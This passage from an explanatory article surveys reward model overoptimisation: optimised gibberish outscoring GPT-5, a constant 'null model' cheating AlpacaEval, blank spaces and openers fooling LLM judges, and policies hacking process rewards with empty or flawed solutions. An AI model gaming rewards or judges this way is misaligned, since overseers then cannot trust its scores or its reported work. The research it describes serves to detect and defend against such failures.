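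If reward models behaved this way, strange text would get a middling score, and an optimiser would gain little by producing it. It isn't clear that they do. The pairwise loss is not among the loss functions that Kang and colleagues list, and it doesn't single out a best constant, since any constant score predicts even odds for every pair. More importantly, a tendency to revert to a constant allows exceptions. In the 100-feature example, strange text also scores about 0 on average, so someone who sampled it at random would conclude that the reward model reverts to a constant, but a step-by-step search would still find a score of +15.

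### Low error and a bad optimal policy

Even very rare exceptions can decide the outcome. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model with low training error can have an optimal policy that performs badly.

Suppose true reward runs from 0 to 1 and the training responses come from some probability distribution. Let B be a set of bad responses, each with a true reward of 0, whose total probability under that distribution is less than ε. A reward model that scores every response outside B correctly but gives every response in B a score of 1.1 has an average error of less than 1.1ε on the training distribution. If ε is one in a million, the average error is at most about a millionth of a point. But the policy that maximises the model's score writes only responses from B, so its true reward is 0, the lowest possible.

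The argument assumes that the network is flexible enough to represent this reward model and that the optimiser can choose any policy. It shows that such a reward model can have low error, but not that training is likely to produce one.

A KL penalty relaxes the second assumption but does not remove the problem. Suppose that β = 0.1, the base policy writes a response from B once in a trillion times, and all its other responses have the same score. If responses from B score about 2.8 points above the rest, the ideal penalised policy writes them half the time. If the training responses come from the base policy, an error of that size on responses from B adds only a few trillionths of a point to the average error.

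A low enough average error guarantees a good policy if the training data cover every possible response. When every response has a probability of at least p, an average error of ε means that the reward model misjudges no response by more than ε/p. The response with the highest score is then at most 2ε/p worse than the best one. With a million equally likely responses, guaranteeing a gap below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.00000005. This guarantee is impractical for real text, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ different sequences of 20 words.

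### What "arbitrary" means

Writers often call scores outside the training data arbitrary, which should mean that the preferences people expressed do not determine those scores. D'Amour and colleagues apply the word to the choice of model. They say that a pipeline sensitive only to held-out performance returns an "arbitrarily chosen" model from among those that perform well.

A score that the training data don't fix still isn't random. A trained reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, and someone who knew its weights could calculate it. Some scores are also more likely than others, because the architecture and the training algorithm favour some kinds of extrapolation. These scores usually aren't high. In the 100-feature example, 94% of random strange texts score 3 or below, and high scores become common only when something selects for them.

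Labels don't record why raters chose one answer over another, so the reward model has to infer their reasons from many comparisons. Zhao calls this inference "underdetermined outside the coverage of the data". The model's score for an unfamiliar answer may still match how raters would judge it, through luck or because the network generalised well, but the labels alone cannot confirm this.

### How much pretraining settles

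The best reason to expect sensible scores on new text is pretraining. A reward model starts as a language model that has already processed an enormous amount of text, and much of what is absent from the preference pairs was covered there. Suppose all the preference pairs are in English, but the pretrained network represents a factual error in roughly the same way in English and French. A weight learned from English errors will then lower the score of French ones, even though no rater compared two French answers. The same overlap between features produced the spurious +15. It helps when the shared direction represents something that matters in both cases, and otherwise does harm.

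On this view, the 100-feature example is too pessimistic because it treats unseen features as unrelated to the ones people judged. Gibberish might activate features such as "incoherent" or "off topic", which ordinary bad answers also activate, and the reward model would then correctly score it low because of those features.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more about the responses that optimisation selected, so pretraining determines a good deal that the preference data leave open. But those models agreed partly because they made the same mistakes. Reward models pretrained on the same corpus still made different choices when the seed and the sample from the corpus differed. These differences between pretraining runs persisted in the larger models.

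Pretraining probably helps most with text that people might plausibly write, such as text on a new topic or in another language. Strings that nobody writes are rare in pretraining data too, so there is less reason to expect a reward model to score them accurately. Greater scale doesn't reliably make up for this. On the doubled titles in the summarisation project, the larger reward model did worse than the smaller one.

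## What do high-scoring nonsense outputs look like?

Some of the highest-scoring nonsense is long, repetitive text made of code fragments and stray words from several languages. Two leading reward models score it above GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found this text through a deliberate search.

Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model that ranked first on the public benchmark RewardBench 2. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to get higher scores from it. Before each response was scored, they used a fixed rule to replace its tokens (word fragments) with others, which turned ordinary sentences into nonsense. The training used only the score as feedback, with no access to the reward model's weights and no KL penalty. Adv-RM, an earlier attack that also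 used reinforcement learning, searched only readable text.

The researchers tried two scramblings, one made by reading one model's output with another model's vocabulary and the other by shuffling a single vocabulary at random. They tested each attack on 100 new prompts, with eight responses per prompt, and compared every response with GPT-5's answer. They also scored strings of 2,048 random tokens, and repeated every test on a sister reward model built on Qwen.

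| Text | Llama-based model: average score | Share beating GPT-5 | Qwen-based model: average score | Share beating GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
| Optimised, mismatched vocabulary | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Optimised, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

All 800 responses from the shuffled-vocabulary attack on the Llama-based model beat GPT-5's answers. On the Qwen-based model, 743 of 800 did.

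### What the gibberish contains

On a test prompt asking for the worst thing about being a graduate student, GPT-5's answer scored +28.75 on the Llama-based model, while a piece of gibberish scored +36.50. The gibberish begins `surveys, and", no pays"); ..Request Thanks%.` and soon starts repeating "všechno", Czech for "everything", alongside a reserved token from the model's vocabulary. "No pays" could almost begin a complaint about student life, but the text never develops into an answer.

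Another prompt asks for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The response from the shuffled-vocabulary attack repeats programming terms such as "Enumeration", "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule". It scored +43.75, while GPT-5's story scored +30.63. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap means the reward model predicts odds of about 500,000 to one that a person would prefer the gibberish. On the same prompt, the Qwen-based model gave +15.56 to text that mixes "LoginPage" with the German for "now" and the Chinese for "tasty". GPT-5's story scored +14.38, so the predicted odds are only about three to one.

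The high scores can depend on nearly the whole text. Zhang and colleagues cut the responses from the mismatched-vocabulary attack on the Llama-based model at intervals of 256 tokens and scored the text before each cut. The shortest openings averaged below zero, and longer ones scored modestly above it. The average was still only about +7 at 1,792 tokens, but it was above +30 at the full 2,048.

During training, the attacking model received a score only for its complete response, so it was not rewarded for making the first half score well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extreme score appears only when the sequence is long enough. But cutting a response short also changes how it ends, so the jump could come from something in the last 256 tokens. Either way, the score jumps, whereas in the answer-length example it rises steadily. A developer who tested only the first 1,700 tokens of these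 responses would have seen scores below those of ordinary good answers.

### Random nonsense scores badly

The Llama-based reward model scored random tokens about 21 points below GPT-5's answers, so it doesn't give high scores to unfamiliar text in general. That fits the argument that pretraining helps a reward model recognise incoherent text.

The exceptions are so rare that random sampling would almost certainly miss them. For a typical prompt, the eight random strings scored from about −4.2 to −2.3, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.6. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the best of 60,000 random strings would score about −0.7, and +43.78 would be more than 70 standard deviations above the average. The real distribution may well have a longer tail, but random sampling would still be an impractical way to find such text.

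Reinforcement learning found this high-scoring nonsense by improving on earlier attempts. Before training, the shuffled text scored −18.15 on average, and only nine of 800 responses beat GPT-5's answer. The shuffling stayed the same during training, so the rise to +43.78 came entirely from changes in what the attacking model wrote. The step-by-step search in the 100-feature example works similarly.

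Zhang and colleagues conclude that their result cannot be "a trivial out-of-distribution effect". They are right if that means a reward model overrating anything unfamiliar, because the random baseline shows that unfamiliarity alone doesn't produce a high score. But the optimised gibberish is out of distribution too, since raters are very unlikely to have compared anything like it, and the baseline doesn't show that the same failure could have happened on familiar text. Extremal Goodhart requires only that some unfamiliar outputs have inflated scores and that an optimiser can find them.

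The baselines also cover only a small part of what counts as "out of distribution". Random tokens and untrained shuffled text are both nonsense, but their average scores on the Llama-based model differ by almost 15 points. Neither baseline repeats a handful of fragments for 2,048 tokens, as the optimised text tends to. Scoring random fragments repeated in this way would show how much of the effect comes from repetition alone.

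On the Qwen-based model, eight of the 800 random strings scored higher than GPT-5's answer. All eight could have come from a single prompt on which GPT-5's answer scored unusually badly, so they aren't strong evidence that random text sometimes gets a high score.

The gibberish might instead exploit a learned shortcut, a feature that went with preferred answers in the training data and that the reward model therefore also rewards in familiar responses. Length is the standard example, but the random strings were at least as long as the optimised ones and scored badly. Extrapolation is the more likely explanation. A version of the retraining test could help settle this. It would train a second reward model on the same preferences, starting from a separately pretrained network. If the gibberish exploits a shortcut in the preference data, it should score highly on the second model too, but if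 its high score is an accident of extrapolation, it often would not. Zhang and colleagues did not run this test.

### Every possible one-word answer

A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than 10^10,000 strings of 2,048 tokens, too many to search completely. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) searched all the one-token answers to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and scored every token in each model's vocabulary. The Llama 3 vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and the Gemma vocabulary about 256,000, including pieces of words, emoji and fragments of code.

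The top-scoring outputs mostly make sense. On the smallest model, built on Gemma 2, "LOVE" came first with a score of 4.56, followed by "felicity" with 4.47. "Wonder", "HOPE", "JOY" and "sonder" were also near the top. The writer John Koenig coined "sonder" in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. On a model with 3 billion parameters built on Llama 3.2, "freedom" scored highest. The code fragment ".life" came sixth, apparently because it contains "life", which is a good answer.

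The researchers scored every answer in this set, so no optimiser could find a higher-scoring one. "LOVE" scores about seven standard deviations above the Gemma-based model's average token, yet it is a good answer, so an extreme score is not in itself a sign of nonsense. The number of candidates may matter more. A few hundred thousand short answers may include little nonsense with an inflated score, while 10^10,000 long ones could include a lot. This comparison with the gibberish results is only suggestive, because the reward models and prompts also differed.

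The Gemma-based model's lowest-scoring tokens are mostly slurs, profanities and words for violence. "Killers" and "massacres" both scored −9.31. "Pathologist" scored −9.25, about four points below the average token, even though many of the other tokens are meaningless fragments. Pathologists often appear in writing about deaths and murder investigations, so the network may represent "pathologist" similarly to words for violence. A penalty learned for violent answers would then also lower the score of this harmless word, through the same kind of overlap as in the politeness example.

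Other low scores look more like learned shortcuts. The model built on Llama 3.2 gave "homosexuals" a score of −11.31, close to the −11.43 it gave the code fragment ".assertFalse". Christian and colleagues suggest that words for minority groups appear disproportionately often in training responses labelled unsafe or rejected. A reward model can then learn to penalise the words themselves, whatever the response says about the group. This would be a structural fault, like the skin-lesion classifier's reliance on ink marks.

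Some answers scored well whatever the question was. "Sonder" did well both as the best thing ever and as the worst, and so did non-committal answers such as "depends". Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, and did so in all ten models when the prompt asked for the best thing ever. Christian and colleagues think this preference may come from pretraining. It would usually lower the scores of strange text, which could be one reason that random strings score badly.

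### Reward models disagree about the extremes

These two models came from the same developer, but their lowest-scoring tokens were very different. The Llama-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to pieces of code, and to few of the violent words that filled the bottom of the Gemma-based model's ranking.

Christian and colleagues compared how reward models rank over 7,000 things, people and concepts from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two items they rank higher. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between two reward models was 0.55. Ignoring ties, this means two models put a random pair in the same order about 78% of the time. The average correlation between a reward model and the website's visitors was 0.29, or agreement on about 65% of pairs. The visitors' ranking is a weak standard for judging the models, because the visitors aren't a representative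 sample and they see pictures that the models don't.

The disagreement over the top-ranked answer is easier to interpret. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first as the greatest thing, person or concept. One ranked "Sports bra" first, and another "Gödel, Escher, Bach", a book by Douglas Hofstadter. A developer who optimised against the "Sports bra" model would get an answer that none of the other nine ranked first.

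This resembles the underspecification that Eisenstein and colleagues found, but it is weaker evidence because these ten models differ in size, developer and training procedure as well as random seed. Christian and colleagues found that the pretrained network helped explain which models ranked tokens alike, even after they accounted for each model's benchmark ranking.

### Longer answers on one reward model

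Scoring every longer answer is impossible, so Christian and colleagues used a search that repeatedly swaps tokens, guided by the reward model's gradients. They ran it on their smallest model, which was built on Gemma 2. For the same one-word question, it found "LOVE" placed between the asterisks that mark bold text, which scored 9.05, nearly twice the score of "LOVE" alone. The likely cause is a shortcut. If preferred answers in the training data often used bold text, the model could have learned to reward the asterisks, even in a one-word reply where they add nothing.

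When the researchers dropped the one-word limit and asked for the best thing ever, one search produced a cheerful tribute to "authentic Love" that scored 9.68 and ends "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" Another string, which scored 9.34, says there is no universal best thing and then congratulates the reader. High-scoring answers about the worst thing ever also tended to call the question subjective, and one includes the line "This famous response WINS!" These strings are ungrammatical, but they are on topic and sound like a friendly chatbot. Strings of code fragments scored lowest, down to −16.97.

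Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on their models, where the highest-scoring text included code fragments. Their attack could write up to 2,048 tokens and trained on thousands of prompts, while this search changed short strings of fixed length for one prompt at a time. The search may have stopped at good scores near where it started. But the contrast also means that nobody can recognise high-scoring nonsense by a fixed list of ingredients, because the same kind of fragment can be among the worst answers on one reward model and help text score highly on another.

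### A constant answer that wins benchmarks

AI judges read a response and write a verdict, so they can fail in ways that a reward model with a single numerical output may not. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang et al., 2024) tested them with a "null model", a program that gives the same answer to every question. The answer was about 200 tokens long and unrelated to any of the questions. With GPT-4 as the judge, the null model won 86.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 after a correction for length, while the best verified score for a real model at the time was 57.5%. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, about level with the best real model's 82.6, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

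On AlpacaEval, answers that merely praised themselves, repeated for every question, won less than 1% of the time. The successful answer imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, and GPT-4 seems to have mistaken the counterfeit questions and answers in it for the real ones. This is closer to adversarial Goodhart, since a person designed the answer to exploit the judge. It is not a learned shortcut or ordinary extrapolation of a score, because the judge was apparently assessing something other than the actual response.

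A handwritten version of the answer won 76.8% of comparisons with GPT-4 as the judge, but under 3% with either of two Llama 3 models. After an automated search added an optimised opening, the answer won about 95% with both Llama judges. A judge's resistance to a handwritten attack is therefore poor evidence that it will resist an optimised one.

Zheng and colleagues also tried two defences, and neither was reliable. The first gave the attacker only paraphrases of the judge's instructions, but the optimised answer still won 92.1% of comparisons scored by the smaller Llama judge. The second filtered out text to which a language model assigned low probability, but the handwritten answer passed.

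### Judges that accept a blank space

Some judges accept nonsense outputs far shorter than 200 tokens. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied judges that receive a question, a reference answer and a response, and reply yes or no to whether the response matches the reference. They noticed the flaw when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking as correct.

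They then tested ten near-empty responses on five sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and general reasoning. Four of the responses were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and the rest were openers in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. None contained an answer, so every "yes" verdict was an error.

| Judge | Average error rate | Highest rate for one response on one question set |
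|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Llama 3 70B had its highest error rate on competition mathematics, where it accepted a blank space as the correct answer 95.1% of the time. GPT-4o accepted a blank space for 35.9% of grade-school arithmetic questions and a colon for 24.4%.

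Larger judges did not consistently make fewer errors. Among Qwen2.5 models, the error rate was lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, but that model was too weak to be a useful judge. The rate rose at 1.5 to 3 billion, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five attempts did not reliably help. This lowered the average error rate of the 72-billion-parameter model from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised that of the 7-billion-parameter model from 12.6% to 40.4%.

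A survey, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), attributes the failure to judges that solve the question themselves instead of grading the response, and adds that larger models do this more. Zhao and colleagues offer only a preliminary hypothesis about the cause, but one of their experiments supports the survey's explanation. When they removed the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B's error rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on high-school mathematics. On one set of general reasoning questions, however, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so something else must contribute there.

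If the survey is right, the failure combines a learned shortcut with extrapolation. Solving the question itself may help the judge grade full solutions, because a wrong solution visibly conflicts with the judge's own. A blank space contains no answer to compare, so the judge may end up comparing its own correct answer with the reference and replying yes. The shortcut works tolerably on familiar responses but fails on blank ones, which the judge rarely sees.

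### How well the fix has held up

Zhao and colleagues tried to close this gap with more training data. They took 20,000 generated solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They added the fragments to 160,000 ordinary grading examples and fine-tuned two Qwen models on the combined set. The smaller model, Master-RM-7B, accepted the ten near-empty responses only 0.1% of the time, although none of the ten was in its training data. It also agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did.

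Most of the improvement came from training on ordinary grading examples. The model that Master-RM-7B started from had an average error rate of 12.6%, while a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on the 160,000 ordinary examples alone averaged 1.1%. The extra fragments mattered most in the worst cases, where they cut the highest error rate for any one pairing of response and question set from 11.5% to 2.9%.

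*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) tested judges harder than a fixed list of ten responses does, by running an automated search for short, natural-looking strings that make a judge output "yes". It covered six general-purpose judges on four question sets each. In 22 of the 24 combinations, at least one of the strings it found fooled the judge on more than 90% of the questions. A single ordinary word followed by a comma fooled one 30-billion-parameter Qwen judge on 50% to 87% of questions, depending on the question set.

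Master-RM did much better, but at least one of the new strings still fooled it on about 2% to 10% of questions, whereas the original ten almost never did. None of the new strings fooled it when Li and colleagues added them to the end of a wrong solution instead of using them as the whole response. The extra training therefore transferred well to nonsense the developers had not thought of, though a search could still find exceptions.

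The problem extends beyond judges that answer yes or no. Li and colleagues gave strings they had found using a small Llama judge to a 70-billion-parameter reward model that scores responses from 1 to 5. On average, the strings scored at least 4 in 80.9% of cases, compared with 37.7% for the bad responses they replaced.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the Qwen judge on strings from their search, then used the fine-tuned judge to train policies. With the original judge, training collapsed in five of ten runs on one set of mathematics problems and in three of ten on another, as policies learned to collect rewards for wrong answers. None of the 20 runs with the fine-tuned judge collapsed.

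## Does ordinary training reach these regions, and what happens to real quality?

Ordinary training can easily go past the point where true reward starts to fall. Researchers have seen this in video games, summaries, chat answers, mathematics and medical advice. The outputs get worse but usually stay readable, unlike the gibberish that a deliberate search finds.

### Atari games and Reddit summaries

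Atari games have a built-in score, so researchers can compare a reward model's predictions with how well an agent plays. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained reward models for these games from preferences and demonstrations. In one test, they froze the fully trained reward model from their best run and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The predicted reward kept rising while the agent's actual game score collapsed. Leike and colleagues reproduce this result as an example of gaming a reward model.

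Normally, the reward model and the agent train at the same time. If the agent finds a loophole, the next batch of feedback covers the new behaviour, and the reward model can learn to score it lower. The new agent, however, could explore behaviour that the old one had never shown, with no further feedback to correct the scores.

An Atari agent can only give the reward model inputs that it reaches by playing. Leike and colleagues point out that this makes attacking the reward model harder than in most research on adversarial inputs, where the attacker can construct any input. A language model has more freedom because it writes the reward model's input.

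Stiennon and colleagues found a similar pattern in model-written summaries. They optimised policies to different degrees against the same reward model and asked people to judge the summaries. A little optimisation improved them. With more optimisation, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions ran opposite to human preferences. The over-optimised summaries were long, poor and full of quirks, but they still gave the gist of the post.

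### Measuring the rise and fall

Human judgements are too expensive for measuring this curve in detail, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project. They sampled 100,000 pairs of responses from a policy and had the gold model label them, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimised policies against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

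They express the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. If R is the gain in average gold score over the base policy, the curves that fitted best were

R = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficients a and b depend on the proxy and the method of optimisation. The researchers found these formulas by trying different functional forms rather than deriving them from a theory. But the best-of-n formula, which they chose using data up to n = 1,000, then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

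Since d² is the KL divergence, the best-of-n formula can also be written as a·√KL − b·KL. The first term is a benefit with diminishing returns, and the second is a cost that grows by b with every nat, so the cost eventually wins. Take a = 1 and b = 0.2 as an illustration:

| Responses sampled (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
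| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5.0 | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2.5 and falls to zero at d = 5. With these numbers, a developer who sampled 100 responses per prompt would get 94% of the greatest possible gain, and one who sampled 60,000 would still get 93%. Doing worse than the base policy would take more than 200 billion responses per prompt, far more than anyone would sample.

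Reinforcement learning can move much further from the base policy. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, its formula gives a peak gain of 1.8 at a KL divergence of 20 nats, and the gain falls back to zero at 148 nats. The coefficients for the two methods aren't comparable, so these numbers don't show which method is better. Past 148 nats, the formula predicts a loss that grows without limit. This is an extrapolation, and a real gold model may well have a minimum score.

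The two methods are easier to compare by proxy score than by KL divergence. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the methods gave similar curves. Reinforcement learning started with a wider gap between the two scores but reached a higher peak gold score.

### What the falling term represents

The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, and Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between its slope and a as the amount of regressional Goodhart. If the proxy score rose by 1.4 per unit of d and a were 1, overestimation would account for the difference of 0.4. They expect that the b term, which makes the curve turn down, comes mostly from extremal Goodhart.

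The experiment's design gives some support to this reading. The proxies were trained on the policy's responses from before optimisation, so the KL divergence also indicates how far the optimised policy has moved from the kind of text they were trained on. The coefficient b was smaller for larger proxies, which the researchers interpret as greater robustness.

But this is an interpretation of curves fitted to average scores, and the experiment didn't separate errors on unfamiliar responses from errors on familiar ones. A larger proxy probably makes fewer errors of both kinds, so a smaller b doesn't distinguish them either. Moreover, in best-of-n the base policy wrote every selected response, even if it would rarely write anything similar.

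### Bigger reward models, more labels and a KL penalty

Both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, though, a hardly changed, and larger proxies did better because b was smaller. Reducing b has a large effect in these formulas. In the best-of-n example, halving it to 0.1 doubles the peak gain to 2.5 and moves the peak from 6 nats to 25.

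More labels helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Repeating the same labels barely helped. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

The size of the policy mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better. The gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although a more capable policy might be expected to exploit the proxy sooner. The experiment compared only these two sizes, both small by current standards.

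The result on KL penalties is the most awkward for standard practice. Adding a penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but the gold score at that divergence stayed the same. The penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve, so it affected the gold score just as stopping early would. That can still be useful, but only if the developer knows roughly where the gold score peaks, which the proxy score doesn't show. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings, and they ran all their other reinforcement learning experiments without a penalty.

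### Retraining the reward model along the way

The Atari result suggests an obvious remedy, which is to keep collecting labels on what the policy currently writes. Gao and colleagues use their formula to estimate how much this would help. Suppose a developer divides a total distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each one. Each round then covers a distance of d/k, and the gains add up to

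R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

Retraining over k rounds adds b·d·log k to the gain from a single round. In the reinforcement learning example with b = 0.4, the single-round gain peaked at 1.8, when d = 4.5. Splitting the same distance into two rounds adds 0.4 × 4.5 × log 2, or about 1.2, for a total of 3.0. Only the b term changes, so if the researchers' interpretation is right, retraining reduces extremal Goodhart and leaves regressional Goodhart unchanged.

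The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It can't hold for every k, because the formula would then give unlimited gains from ever more frequent retraining. Gao and colleagues left the experiment to future work. According to Wang and colleagues, Wolf and others later found that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation, but that each round helps less than the one before. The assumption of constant coefficients is therefore probably too optimistic.

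### When the gold model is wrong

A gold reward model makes the measurements cheap, but it is still a reward model and can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues give an example of this, though for a different reason. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the proxy is a small reward model with 12 million parameters.

| Responses sampled (n) | Subject of the selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
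|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-10 finds the right answer, a sponge, but best-of-30,000 replaces it with a wrong answer, a pothole, that the proxy scores higher. The gold model also scores the pothole above the sponge, so by the experiment's measure best-of-30,000 gave the best answer in this table, although anyone who knows the riddle would disagree.

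One riddle is weak evidence about the averages, but it illustrates a limitation that Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Their set-up measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not any gap between the gold model and what people want. They also note that reward models may be substantially correlated. The gold model and the proxies all use the GPT-3 architecture, and reward models with similar pretraining can share errors on unusual text. If the gold model and a proxy both overrate the same strange response, the experiment counts it as a success. The real decline could therefore start earlier than these curves suggest.

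### A 2026 revision

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the developer allows, the gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K}).

This follows from a simple model in which the true reward of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy limited to K nats of KL divergence can't gain more than σ√(2K), however much information about the rewards is available. The data impose a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and give no information about any others, so a policy can't do better than pick the best response that appeared in a comparison. If a fraction p of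 all responses is relevant to any one prompt, this limits the gain to σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)).

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each of 1,000 prompts, they sampled 600 responses from a small Qwen model and paired them off, which gave 300,000 comparisons in the largest dataset. They report that the rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. It also fitted better than the alternatives they tried, with both clean and noisy labels, and with both best-of-n and a method that reweights the policy's responses.

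Because of the logarithm, extra data help slowly. If each response is relevant to only one of the 1,000 prompts, 300,000 comparisons limit the gain to about 3.6 standard deviations, and allowing more than about 6.4 nats of KL divergence brings no benefit. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limits to only 4.2 standard deviations and 8.7 nats.

The model explains the rise and the levelling off better than the fall. In the model, unlabelled responses are as good as any others on average, so a policy trained towards spuriously high scores on them falls back to the base policy's average quality, but no lower. The model could explain why real policies can do worse than that only if unfamiliar responses were worse than average, as gibberish is.

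In a follow-up described in Wang and colleagues' survey, Rafailov and others found a similar decline in language models trained directly on comparisons with no separate reward model, sometimes before training had gone through the data once. The survey calls the decline a "structural guarantee" for flawed scores. That goes too far, because Gao and colleagues fitted curves to one family of models, and a proxy whose only flaw is independent, normally distributed noise never produces a decline.

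### High scores for reasoning that fails

The gold models in these studies are themselves learned, but mathematics offers a more objective standard because an answer is either right or wrong. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used this standard to test process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the whole response. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, with the process reward model's score as the only reward. They used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

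They ran this with two process reward models. Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter model estimates at each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and they used its score for the last step. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model looks for the first mistake, and they used its lowest score for any step.

| Process reward model | Score during training | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | Rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 | Never above 3–4% |
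| Qwen 7B | Reached 1.0 within 100 steps | Fell to 0% |

With the Skywork model, the policy learned to write elaborate but flawed solutions. To find out how much of the higher score came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had the solutions reworded without changing their mathematical content. On problems from the 2025 competition, training had raised the policy's average score from 0.246 to 0.641. Rewording lowered it to 0.472, which removed 43% of the gain. The other 57% isn't evidence of better mathematics, since the policy still solved almost none of the training problems.

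With the Qwen model, the policy ended up giving the same answer to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no mistake, so a model that checks for mistakes would not lower its score. It resembles the openers that fooled AI judges, but it isn't clearly a case of extrapolation, because the score may have been accurate for what the process reward model was built to detect. The fault was in using the absence of mistakes as a reward for solving the problem, and it would remain even if every step score were perfect.

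In a direct attack tested in the same study, an optimiser added up to 100 tokens to flawed solutions to raise their scores. The attack raised the average score to 0.95 on the small Skywork model but failed on the Qwen model. Ordinary training still drove the Qwen model's score to the maximum almost immediately, so the attack's failure did not show that the Qwen model was safer to train against. The attack had to leave the flawed steps in place, and the lowest-scoring step set the total, whereas the policy could leave those steps out.

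These runs show that a process reward can rise without accuracy improving, but they provide little evidence about damage to a capable policy. A policy that solves hardly any problems has little accuracy to lose and few correct solutions to reinforce. For a stronger policy, better reasoning might have been the easier way to score well.

### Medical and scientific answers graded with rubrics

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found that the gold score rose and then fell when the proxy was an AI judge. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to answer medical and scientific questions. Each training question had a rubric, averaging about 30 criteria in medicine, and GPT-4o mini judged which criteria an answer met. Every 20 training steps, the researchers tested the policy on a separate benchmark, where both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet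 4.6, graded its answers. The stronger judge's score served as the gold score. That judge cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini, so they didn't use it for training.

The two scores initially rose together on the medical benchmark. The 8-billion-parameter model's gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while its proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. On the scientific benchmark, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

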